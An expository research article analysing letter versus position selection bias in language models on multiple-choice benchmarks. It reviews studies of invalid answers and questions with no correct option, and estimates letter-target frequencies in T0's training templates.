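If a model answers C, magma, to the earlier question about the Earth's core, it may favour the letter C, the third position, or the answer "magma" itself. The table shows what the model would answer under each explanation after a researcher changes the prompt.

| Options in the prompt | Favours the letter C | Favours the third place | Believes it is magma |
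|---|---|---|---|
| **Original:** A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma, D. quartz | C (magma) | C (magma) | C (magma) |
| **Letters move:** D. basalt, C. iron, B. magma, A. quartz | C (iron) | B (magma) | B (magma) |
| **Contents move:** A. quartz, B. magma, C. iron, D. basalt | C (iron) | C (iron) | B (magma) |
| **Both move together:** D. quartz, C. magma, B. iron, A. basalt | C (magma) | B (iron) | C (magma) |
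| **No letters:** basalt, iron, magma, quartz | no preference left | magma | magma |
| **New symbols:** P. basalt, Q. iron, R. magma, S. quartz | no C to choose | R (magma) | R (magma) |

Moving the letters reveals a letter preference, moving the contents reveals a real belief about the answer, and moving both together reveals a position preference. Any two of these reorderings are enough to tell the three explanations apart.

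The last two changes are harder to interpret. A model may also favour some of the new symbols, and without letters, the researcher has to identify the model's answer in some other way.

### Why moving the correct answer is not enough

Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) also used Zheng and colleagues' test of moving every correct answer to the same letter. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, they applied it to 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams, swapping the correct option with the one in the target position and leaving the other two alone. Some models did worse when the correct answer was D. The researchers point out that this test can't show whether those models avoid the letter D or the last position.

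A little algebra shows why. Suppose a model gives each option a score

s = c + a(letter) + b(place),

where c depends on the option's content, and chooses the option with the highest score. If the letters always run from A to D, then A is always first and C is always third. The scores only ever contain the sums a(A) + b(1), a(B) + b(2), a(C) + b(3) and a(D) + b(4). A model with a bonus of 2 for the letter C gives exactly the same answers as one with a bonus of 2 for the third place, however many questions the researcher asks.

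The same goes for rotating or randomly shuffling the answers under fixed letters. The positional skew that Ok and colleagues measured could therefore reflect either bias, and the PriDe correction removes both without separating them.

Papers often use the word "position" for results that could equally be about letters. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao describe a "positional bias" in the GPT-2 models, which consistently chose the first option, A. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answers in MMLU while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. Without solved examples in the prompt, the gap between the best and worst placements was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Selection bias persists in fairly recent models, although it tends to be smaller in large ones. Because each position kept its letter,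 these gaps don't show how much of the bias concerns position.

### Shuffled and missing letters

Zheng and colleagues ran the first large study to separate the two biases, testing 20 models on MMLU, the harder of the two ARC science sets, and CommonsenseQA. They shuffled the letters, so that the labels might run B, D, A, C, and in a separate test removed them.

With shuffled letters, each letter stands about equally often in each place. A preference for a place is then spread evenly over the letters and can't make one letter's recall higher than another's. If position bias were the main cause, the recall deviation should nearly vanish. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with deviations in percentage points:

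| Labels | Deviation, MMLU | Deviation, ARC | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2% | 84.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9% | 80.3% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7% | 84.9% |
| a, b, c, d | 6.8 | 2.1 | 67.0% | 83.1% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 65.8% | 82.3% |
| (A), (B), (C), (D) | 8.1 | 4.0 | 66.5% | 82.4% |

Shuffling the letters hardly changed the deviation, while removing them almost eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that letter bias was the main cause of selection bias and that position bias was weaker and less regular. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the evidence is good. Shuffling did lower accuracy by about 4 points, probably because lists with jumbled labels are unusual and confusing.

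For the other models, removing the letters lowered the deviation by an average of 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, the average fell from 12.4 to 6.0, so about half of the deviation remained when there were no letters to prefer. MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions, so chance can explain less than one point of what remained. The effect varied widely between models. The deviation fell from 17.4 to 2.6 for LLaMA-13B, but only from 6.7 to 6.1 for Falcon-40B.

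When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters, they also changed how they scored the open models, from comparing the probabilities of the letters to comparing the average log-likelihoods of the option texts. Some of the fall in deviation may therefore come from the new scoring method. Accuracy also fell, by an average of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, which they attribute to this method. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results are easier to interpret because it wrote out its answer in both conditions.

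#### The Llama 2 exceptions

For two Llama 2 models, removing the letters increased the deviation on MMLU and ARC:

| Model | MMLU, with letters | MMLU, without | ARC, with letters | ARC, without | CommonsenseQA, with letters | CommonsenseQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0 | 11.2 | 27.4 | 8.5 | 28.4 | 9.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.5 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.1 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

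The increases for the 70B model are under one point and could be noise. The evidence is clearer for the 13B model, whose deviation also rose on both tests when the prompt included five solved examples. On CommonsenseQA, three other models had a higher deviation without letters.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that letter bias and position bias can counteract each other. In the algebra above, a bonus of 2 for the letter A and a penalty of 2 for the first place would cancel out, and the model would look unbiased. Taking away the letters would remove the bonus and leave the penalty. A small deviation with ordinary letters therefore doesn't rule out two large biases in opposite directions.

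Something similar may happen when models write multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined where models put the correct answer in questions they wrote. When the options had letters, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B, and nearly all models put it at D too rarely. When the prompt asked for four answers without labels, the correct one moved towards the front of the list. The letters seem to have reduced a preference for the first position. However, writing a question is a different task from answering one.

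### Letters and places moved separately

Later researchers have disagreed about which bias matters more. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, reviews this work and describes the direction of the bias as disputed but its size as well established.

The most direct challenge to Zheng and colleagues is *Unveiling Selection Biases*, by Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024). They asked six models each question twice, once in its normal form and once reversed, using all three reorderings from the table of predictions. They measured the fluctuation rate, which is how often the chosen option changed. Here are their results for MMLU and WinoGrande, a commonsense test with two options per question. The Llama 2 models are the chat versions.

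| Model | MMLU: letters move | MMLU: both move | MMLU: contents move | WinoGrande: letters move | WinoGrande: both move | WinoGrande: contents move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 15.9% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 23.9% | 10.3% | 34.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 19.0% | 32.1% | 36.3% | 15.1% | 45.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.2% | 31.0% | 28.8% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 40.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5% | 66.4% | 74.5% | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
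| Llama 2 13B | 38.9% | 39.2% | 54.7% | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.1% | 49.6% | 42.6% | 96.3% | 20.1% | 100.0% |

For the three commercial models, moving letters and contents together changed more answers than moving the letters alone in 17 of 18 comparisons, with PaLM 2 on WinoGrande the only exception. These models therefore depended more on the order of the options than on their letters. Both reversed prompts list the letters backwards, from D to A, so the unusual sequence affects both results and the comparison is fair in that respect.

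The WinoGrande results for Llama 2 show both preferences. The 7B model kept the same option when only the letters swapped places and changed it when the options swapped places along with their letters, so it was choosing by position. The 13B model did the opposite, so it was choosing by letter, and the 70B model mostly did the same. Moving only the contents would not have revealed this difference, because it changed nearly every answer from all three models.

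#### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies tested different releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zheng and colleagues found almost no position bias, while Wei and colleagues found that the order of the options mattered more than their letters.

The most likely explanation is that they measured different things. The fluctuation rate, like the flip rate, counts every changed answer, while the recall deviation measures only a consistent preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo could therefore consistently prefer some letters and also be sensitive to the order of the options without preferring any position.

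When *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions* (2026) removed the letters from questions about images, the answers of three model families still depended on the order of the options. In one example, the correct answer stayed in the same position while the other options moved, and the model switched from the correct "Mickey Mouse" to "Bugs Bunny". The order of the wrong options can also affect how the model compares them, so a preference for a fixed position isn't needed to explain such a change.

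#### The "(B)" case

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) found a letter preference by accident while using the 7B chat version of Llama 2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They describe the test in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They gave the model 10,000 short extracts, half positive and half negative. Their prompt offered "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive" and ended with an open bracket, and they compared the model's scores for "A" and "B" as the next token.

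The model classified 100% of the positive extracts correctly but only 15% of the negative ones. It could have had a preference for positive answers, for the last option or for the letter B. They tested these possibilities in two steps:

- **Swapping the contents.** With "(A) Positive" and "(B) Negative", the model mostly answered "(B) Negative". This ruled out a general preference for positive answers, but B was still last.
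- **Putting B first.** The model now favoured the first option, which was still B. This ruled out a preference for the last option.

It was less confident when B came first, probably because that order is so unusual. But the preference had followed the letter.

They then replaced the letters, offering "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative", and the model classified 75% of the positive extracts and 96% of the negative ones correctly. This solved most of their practical problem, but it's a less clean test than putting B first, because P and N are the initials of the two answers and may also have made the task easier. The remaining errors lean towards "Negative", which now had a new letter and stood last, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

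In Wei and colleagues' tests on WinoGrande, the same 7B chat model's choices followed position almost perfectly. Both tasks had two options, but the wording and the method of reading the answer differed. Whether a model follows letters or positions can evidently change from one test to another.

Whether position or symbol has the stronger effect also varies between models on the same task. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) had models choose the better of two answers. Position had the stronger effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which tended to choose the later answer, while symbols had the stronger effect on GPT-4o.

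### Replacing the letters with other symbols

In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) changed only the symbols in front of the options, for example from A, B, C, D to i, ii, iii, iv, and accuracy varied by about 10 percentage points. They then looked for the parts of the models responsible, focusing on attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model uses when processing a later one.

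Measurements of causal effects inside the models traced the bias to a small subset of attention heads. The heads with the largest effects usually attended only to the option symbols, while those with smaller effects spread their attention over the question and the options' contents. Adjusting the activity of the responsible heads reduced the bias and improved accuracy, with the strongest adjustments made to the heads with the largest effects. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and answers, because changing the heads' activity changed the result.

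Showing a letter bias, though, requires counting how often the model chose each symbol, because accuracy can change without one. A model could favour none of the roman numerals and still do worse because it is bad at connecting "iii" with the text that follows it.

New symbols can also change how software divides the prompt into tokens. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models on questions about images, using 48 formats that combined four sets of symbols with different punctuation. Although they rotated the options to control for order, one model's accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between two formats. For some models, "(A)" became the tokens "(A" and ")", with no separate token for "A", and accuracy often fell when this happened. Gemma-3, which always kept the symbol separate, had the least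 variable accuracy.

#### When a strong letter hides the position

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), a study of opinion surveys, found that small models favoured A. To test whether they favour letters that often start English sentences, the study replaced B with I, which starts them even more often than A. With letters and order randomised, the small models favoured I.

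When the researchers instead used letters that are about equally common in English, letter bias decreased somewhat but position bias became much stronger. Because each question gets only one answer, a strong preference for A can leave the order of the options little influence. Without that preference, the order may decide more of the answers the model is uncertain about. The deviation that remains without letters may therefore overstate how much position matters when letters are present.

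#### Questions without a right answer

In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) went further and removed the meaning from the questions. Their NonsenseQA consists of 1,000 questions and answers made of random words, with an arbitrary option marked as correct. A model with no other information about the answer should score about 25%.

In one experiment, five solved examples came before each question. When the correct answer was moved to a particular letter, it was moved to that letter in the examples too, so a model could score well by copying the pattern. Several of the 13 models had median scores above 95%. The examples' answers came up in some models' written reasoning, while other models seemed to use the pattern without any mention of it.

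Nowak and colleagues then labelled every option with the same dash and asked for the text of the answer. Median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 points. Several models came close to 25%, while others stayed around 50%. The dashes removed the letter clue but didn't change where the correct answer appeared in the examples, so the models that stayed around 50% may have copied a position instead. The models also had to give a different kind of answer, which may account for some of the fall.

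Solved examples can therefore create either bias during the test itself. In Li and colleagues' experiment, adding five examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap between placements from 15.3 to 56.9 points but lowered GPT-5.2's from 3.6 to 2.2.

### The favourite letter varies

Lelièvre and colleagues contrast their finding that some models avoid D with a preference for A that they attribute to Zheng and colleagues. But Zheng and colleagues did not find one letter that all the models favoured. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models they tested when all the correct answers were moved to one letter.

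| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 59.5% | 58.6% | 65.8% | 44.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |

Falcon-40B scored highest when the correct answer was C, and its instruction-tuned version scored highest when the correct answer was D. The tuning may have changed the preference, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the tuning was responsible. Solved examples in the prompt can also change a model's preference. LLaMA-30B chose C too rarely without examples and too often with five.

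On the ARC questions in their normal order, five of Wei and colleagues' six models chose C more often than it was correct, which was 26.5% of the time. The three commercial models chose it only 2 to 4 percentage points more often than that, but Llama 2 13B chose it 43.4% of the time and the 70B version 41.7%. The 7B version chose A 57.4% of the time and never chose D. A preference for C like the one reported for T0-3B is therefore not unusual, but C was the third option in these counts too, so we can't tell from them whether the models preferred the letter or the position.

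Models can also show almost no preference on easy questions and a strong one on hard questions. For *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) built 63,894 questions from six image datasets. In each question, a model had to match a picture, for example of a bird, with one of four descriptions. They spread the correct answers evenly over the letters. The wrong descriptions came from unrelated categories, such as vehicles or food, in the easy version and from very similar species or products in the hard version.

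On the easy questions, the three models chose the letters in roughly even proportions. On the hard bird questions without species names, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as A was correct. This preference remained when the options were labelled from D to A, which suggests a preference for the letter rather than for the first position. InternVL2.5-8B had only a moderate preference for A.

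The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B are less clear. According to a figure caption, the model prefers the first option under both label orders, which would be position bias. But according to the main text, it prefers C under the normal order and D under the reversed order, where D is the first option. A fixed preference for one letter or one position would not explain the results in the main text.

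## Answers that were not among the options

T0-3B ranked E highly when the options ran only from A to D. Researchers often call such an answer "invalid", but they use that word for several different things. The examples below use the four-option question about the Earth's core, where the correct answer is B, iron.

| What happens | Example |
|---|---|
| The model names an unoffered letter | It answers "E". |
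| The answer contains no letter that a scorer can extract | It answers "The core is mostly metal." |
| The model puts probability on tokens outside the allowed set | Its most probable first token is "The", although it goes on to write "The answer is B." |
| The model chooses an offered option when every option is wrong | After a researcher replaces "iron" with "granite", it answers "B". |

Only the first is directly relevant to the idea that answer counts in training shaped T0-3B's letters. A model that learned to write E from five-option questions might also write it after four options. Refusals, opening words such as "The" and choices among wrong options can occur without any habit of writing E. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) makes a similar distinction for tasks such as labelling the names in a text, separating responses in the wrong format from well-formed responses whose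 label is not permitted. An answer of E to a four-option question would belong to the second group.

The evidence from T0-3B falls short of the first row, because it shows E only among the model's most probable tokens.

### How often models give invalid answers

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) gives "(E)" on a four-option question as its example of an invalid output. The study tested four open models on three benchmarks with nine kinds of prompt, some of which left out the question or the options. In 100 of the 108 combinations, more than 95% of the outputs named a valid letter. With ordinary prompts, only Falcon 40B on MMLU fell below that level, at 85.2%. The lowest rate was 67.4%, for Phi-2 when it had to guess the missing question first.

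These figures don't show how many of the invalid outputs were an E. The prompts also contained 5 to 25 solved examples with answers spread over the letters, which may have discouraged responses outside those letters. That effect could be small, though. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) measured how often models stayed within a set of labels such as A to J, and found that adding three examples improved this only slightly, by an amount that was not statistically significant.

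Balepur and colleagues gave each invalid output a score of 0.25, the expected score of a random guess, because they thought the unusual prompts often caused these outputs. They repeated the analysis with a score of zero and reached the same conclusions. On the ordinary MMLU prompt, Falcon's accuracy is 3.7 points higher when invalid outputs score 0.25 than when they score zero.

More recent models can have very low rates of invalid responses. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, studied how models react to claims about what someone else answered. They count a response as invalid if it has no extractable letter, gives several incompatible letters, is a refusal, or names a letter outside that question's options. They report the invalid rate separately and exclude these responses from their main measure.

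When the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a source, the invalid rate was 11.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.2% for Gemma-4-31B-it, and 0.0% for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B. The average across the models was 4.9% with a plain prompt and between 1.6% and 2.7% when the prompt said that an expert or a majority had chosen a particular option.

The rates here count unoffered letters and refusals together, so they give only an upper limit on unoffered letters. Each model answered 20,000 of the prompts that contained a wrong claim. The rates for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B round to 0.0%, so each named fewer than 10 unoffered letters. Claude's 11.0% could include many such letters or none. All these prompts asked for exactly one option letter and mentioned an offered one, so they were not a hard test of whether models keep to the offered letters.

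No figure from 2025 or 2026 appears to count answers of E to four-option questions on their own. Two results come close:

- *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 and Nova Pro on 400 legal questions in Ukrainian. When Cyrillic letters replaced A to D, none of the models ever answered with a Latin letter. Zero in 400 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%.
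- *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that listed the candidate answers without letters, which made every letter an unoffered one. Models gave a letter in 0.4% of responses.

Both tests show that models rarely answer with familiar letters when the prompt uses other labels or none, but they don't measure how often a model answers with a letter past the end of a lettered list. *Obedience or Vigilance?* (Liou, Tang and Yen, 2026) included E as a selectable option after A to D, so a model that chose E was still giving one of the offered letters.

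### When the first token is not an offered letter

Invalid rates look far worse when researchers check the most probable first token instead of the whole answer. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, measured how often that token was a valid letter. They then started the model's reply for it with the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and measured again. These are the results on MMLU:

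| Model | Valid first token | Valid after the added words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |

Most of Llama's replies probably began with something other than a letter, so its 9.5% doesn't mean that it chose E nine times out of ten. When the researchers ranked only the offered letters, without the added words, it got 63.1% of the questions right.

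The first token can also be a valid option letter without being the model's answer. In "A possible answer could be C", for example, "A" is only an article. This is less likely with E because it isn't an English word, although the token "E" can begin a longer word.

Probability outside the allowed set doesn't always affect which answer wins. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) considers wordings that compete with an offered answer for probability. They can't change the winner if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. In the five-letter example from the first section, E's probability of 0.30 was larger than the 0.05 gap between C and A, so it could have changed the winner.

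#### An unoffered letter from a quoted question

Even when a model clearly answers with a letter that was not offered, the cause may not be a preference for that letter. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a software library that estimates a model's confidence in its own answers. The library's prompt quotes a question and a possible answer, then asks whether that answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". On 500 MMLU questions, the most probable next token was C or D 179 times for Qwen3-4B, 215 times for Qwen3-8B and 129 times for Qwen3-14B.

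The models were often solving the quoted question instead of judging the possible answer. The quoted question had its own options A to D and an instruction to answer with a letter. When the researchers deleted that instruction, the three models' most probable token was a letter from A to D on 0, 0 and 3 questions. In another test, they gave a wrong letter as the possible answer, and the most probable token was still the quoted question's correct letter, C or D, on 102, 132 and 80 questions.

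A model could answer E in the same way if an earlier part of the prompt contained a five-option question. When a model answers with a letter that was not among the options, the first thing to check is therefore whether that letter was an option elsewhere in the prompt.

### Questions with no correct option

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, studied the fourth kind of invalid answer. They gave models questions with two wrong options and the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". The questions came from a set of simple additions, MMLU (400 questions) and a medical exam dataset (200 questions). A response counted as a success if it pointed out that neither option was correct or gave the right answer anyway. In a control test, one of the two options was correct.

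On the additions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 100% in the control test. When both options were wrong, GPT-4o scored 0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.1% and Llama 3.1-405B 42.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 99% when the prompt included a warning that the answer might not be among the options.

For a few model families, the researchers could compare the base model, which has had only general text training, with later versions. This table shows success rates on the additions without a warning:

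| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99.0% | – | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9% | – | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.0% | – | 39.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92.0% | 12.0% | 100.0% |

Later training usually lowered the score, but DeepSeekMath's final version is a clear exception. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B also did not score higher than its later version on MMLU. Some of the base models' advantage may come from being worse at following instructions, since a model that does not follow "Respond solely with A or B" has more room to write the correct sum.

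#### Why this is compliance and not a letter prior

A letter prior affects which letter a model gives. Góral and colleagues mainly measured whether a model gives one of the offered letters at all, and that depended heavily on the instructions. In a follow-up test without a warning, removing "Respond solely with A or B" raised the success rate from 9% to 84% and lowered the share of A answers from 59% to 11%. If the remaining answers were all B, A was about twice as common as B with or without the instruction. The model may well have favoured A or the first position, but this preference hardly changed when the instruction was removed, even though the model picked a wrong option far less often.

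Other results suggest that the models were complying with the multiple-choice format. When asked to reason before answering, Claude 3 Haiku worked out that 59 + 63 is 122 and then chose "B. 123". When the options for a sum were random nouns, such as "chair" and "apple", Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini still picked one. Llama 3.1-405B and the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B always objected.

People also sometimes choose a listed option when none is correct. Fifty volunteers answered 27 ordinary multiple-choice sums and three with no correct option. They averaged 26.5 correct answers on the ordinary sums, but 14 of them failed to spot any of the three faulty ones.

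Newer models still choose an option when none is correct, though less often. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. They told the models to reply "ABSTAIN" if no option was valid and warned them that they would lose a point for a wrong choice. Among responses that could be scored, the share choosing a wrong option ranged from 9.9% for Gemini 3.0 Flash to 52.2% for GPT-4.1 nano. It was 11.6% for GPT-5 and 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

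Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time on questions it had answered correctly in every earlier run. Kim and Jung tried changing the penalty for six models, which made little difference, but saying explicitly that there might be no valid option helped all six.

In Góral and colleagues' study, one volunteer answered a faulty question, 6 + 8 with the options A. 15 and B. 16, by writing "C.14". An unoffered letter can therefore be a sensible way to add a missing answer. T0-3B's E could similarly mean that the model rated none of the options A to D as likely to be correct.

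### How to record unoffered letters

The simplest method is to let the model write its answer and keep the full text. The prompt shouldn't list the permitted letters, or the researcher should test it with and without that list. Keeping the text helps with mixed answers such as "E. iron", where E wasn't offered but iron is option B.

The confusion matrix then needs a column for each unoffered letter that appears and another for answers without a letter. Here is an invented example with 100 four-option questions:

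| Gold letter | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Chose D | Wrote E | No letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 20 | 35 | 17 | 5 | 4 |

The model answers 59 of 100 questions correctly and gives nine invalid answers. Its accuracy is 59% if the invalid answers count as wrong, 61.25% if each earns a quarter of a point, and 64.8% if the researcher excludes them. Five of the nine invalid answers were E, but none of these scores shows that, and a single "invalid" column wouldn't either. If the researcher ranked only A to D, all nine would be recorded as ordinary answers.

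If E is often a close second to the answer the model writes, a count of written answers will miss it. The researcher should therefore also record E's probability among all tokens, without renormalising, and include every token for E, with or without a leading space. The text the model writes after an E will show whether the letter is an answer or the start of a word.

Varying the number of options can then show what kind of preference the model has. One way is to take five-option questions whose correct option is A or B and remove wrong options from the end, one at a time. The probabilities below are invented.

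| Options shown | E's probability if the model favours E itself | E's probability if it favours the next letter |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.040 | 0.001 |
| A to C | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| A to D | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| A to E | E is now an offered answer | E is now an offered answer |

The two explanations predict the same result with four options, so a test like the one on T0-3B can't distinguish them, but their predictions differ with two or three options. A model that favours the next letter should also give extra probability to C after two options, D after three and F after five. For comparison, the five-option version shows how probable E is when it labels a real but wrong option.

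To test whether E stands for a missing answer, the researcher can rerun the four-option version with the correct option replaced by a wrong one. If E becomes much more probable, the model is probably reacting to the content of the options. If the model has a fixed preference for E, the probability of E should stay about the same.

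## The argument from answer counts, checked against T0's training data

Strobelt and colleagues spent only two sentences on the idea that answer counts explain T0-3B's odd answers, but it contains several separate claims, and all of them have to be true for it to work:

1. T0's training datasets differ in their answer counts.
2. These differences make some letters more common than others among the targets that T0 learned to write.
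3. T0 learned how common each letter is overall, and relies on this even when a prompt shows which letters are on offer.
4. The resulting letter prior would produce the answers that T0-3B gave on RACE.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about overall frequencies. If a model is trained on equal numbers of four-option and five-option questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters, E is the target in 10% of its training examples. A model that goes by this overall frequency will give E some probability on every question. But a model that takes the number of options into account will give E a 20% chance on five-option questions and almost none on four-option ones, because E was never the answer to those. Adding more five-option questions to its training wouldn't change that. The answer counts also wouldn't lead this second model to favour A, B or C over D, since all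 four letters were correct equally often when there were four options.

RACE questions have four options, so differences in answer counts among the training datasets can bias T0's answers only to the extent that T0 fails to use the list of options in the prompt. T0's developers published their templates and training code, which can be used to estimate how often each letter was the target, and therefore what a prior based on overall letter frequencies would look like.

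### Only 14 templates ask for a letter

T0's training mixture includes 11 multiple-choice datasets. The appendix of *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* prints their templates, with the input and target for each. The table shows how many of these templates have a letter as the target.

| Dataset | Options per question | Templates | Templates with a letter as target | Possible letters |
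|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E (version 1.11) | 5 | 11 | 3 | A–E |
| Cosmos QA | 4 | 13 | 4 | A–D |
| QuAIL | 4 | 13 | 5 | A–D |
| Social IQa | 3 | 6 | 1 | A–C |
| WIQA | 3 | 8 | 1 | A–C |
| QASC | 8 | 8 | 0 | – |
| SciQ | 4 | 5 | 0 | – |
| DREAM | 3 | 5 | 0 | – |
| QuaRTz | 2 | 8 | 0 | – |
| QuaRel | 2 | 5 | 0 | – |
| WikiHop | varies | 9 | 0 | – |

The datasets do differ in their answer counts, so the first claim is true. But only 14 of the 91 templates train T0 to answer with a letter. Most of the others have the text of an option as their target, and some have a yes or no, an explanation of the answer, or a new question.

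QASC, one of the two datasets that Strobelt and colleagues name, has eight options per question, but none of its templates has a letter as its target. Six ask for the text of the correct option, and the other two ask whether a particular option is correct. QASC therefore adds nothing to the count for E, and F, G and H are never letter targets in these datasets. One QuaRel template tells the model not to answer with A or B.

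The other dataset they name is CoS-E, which they describe as having three options. The version in T0's training mixture has five options, and its letter templates run from A to E. TensorFlow's *cos_e* documents an earlier version, 1.0, which has 7,610 training questions instead of 9,741. The figure of three may come from that version.

This correction helps their case, because CoS-E is the only one of the 11 datasets that trains T0 to answer with E. If CoS-E had only three options, none of these templates would have E as a target, and the training mixture could hardly explain why T0-3B ranked E highly.

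WIQA has one template with letter answers. Its questions ask how a change would affect a process such as beach erosion, and its options are always "A: more", "B: less" and "C: no effect". It therefore adds to the targets for A and B as well as C.

T0's training data also sometimes taught it to give an answer that wasn't among the options. Three of the SciQ templates shuffle the options by picking one of 24 orders, but one of these orders repeats a wrong option and leaves out the correct one, which remains the target. With these templates, about one question in 24 therefore trained T0 to write an answer that was missing from the list. These answers were option texts, not letters, so they don't explain the E.

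### How T0's developers weighted the templates

The number of templates matters as much as the number of questions. The training code, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, treats every template as a separate task and normally gives each task a weight equal to the number of training examples in its dataset. A dataset with 10,000 questions and five templates therefore has a total weight of 50,000.

Datasets with more than 500,000 examples follow a different rule. Each of their templates has a weight of 500,000 divided by the number of templates, so the whole dataset counts as about 500,000 examples. As a result, a dataset below the limit can have more weight than a much larger one. Amazon Polarity, a set of product reviews, has 3.6 million training examples and nine templates, but its total weight is about 500,000. Quora Question Pairs has only 363,846 examples, but each of its six templates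 gets the full weight, for a total of almost 2.2 million.

The five datasets with letter targets are all far below the limit. The code also excludes some tasks, for example because their inputs are too long, but it excludes none of the 14 letter templates. The number of letter targets from a dataset is therefore its number of training questions multiplied by its number of letter templates. QuAIL contributes more letter targets than Social IQa because it has more letter templates, although Social IQa has over three times as many questions.

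### The share of each letter

Let n be the number of training questions in a dataset, t its number of letter templates and k its answer count. If the correct answers in each dataset are spread evenly over the letters, each available letter is the target n × t / k times. The share of a letter among all letter targets is then

share of letter = (sum of n × t / k over the datasets that offer the letter) / (sum of n × t over all datasets).

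The table works this out for the five datasets.

| Dataset | Training questions (n) | Letter templates (t) | Letter targets (n × t) | Targets for each available letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 9,741 | 3 | 29,223 | 5,845 |
| Cosmos QA | 25,262 | 4 | 101,048 | 25,262 |
| QuAIL | 10,246 | 5 | 51,230 | 12,808 |
| Social IQa | 33,410 | 1 | 33,410 | 11,137 |
| WIQA | 29,808 | 1 | 29,808 | 9,936 |
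| Total | | | 244,719 | |

For example, the D targets come from CoS-E, Cosmos QA and QuAIL and total about 43,914, or 17.9% of all targets. The 5,845 E targets all come from CoS-E.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without WIQA | 25.6% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 2.7% |
| With WIQA | 26.6% | 26.6% | 26.6% | 17.9% | 2.4% |

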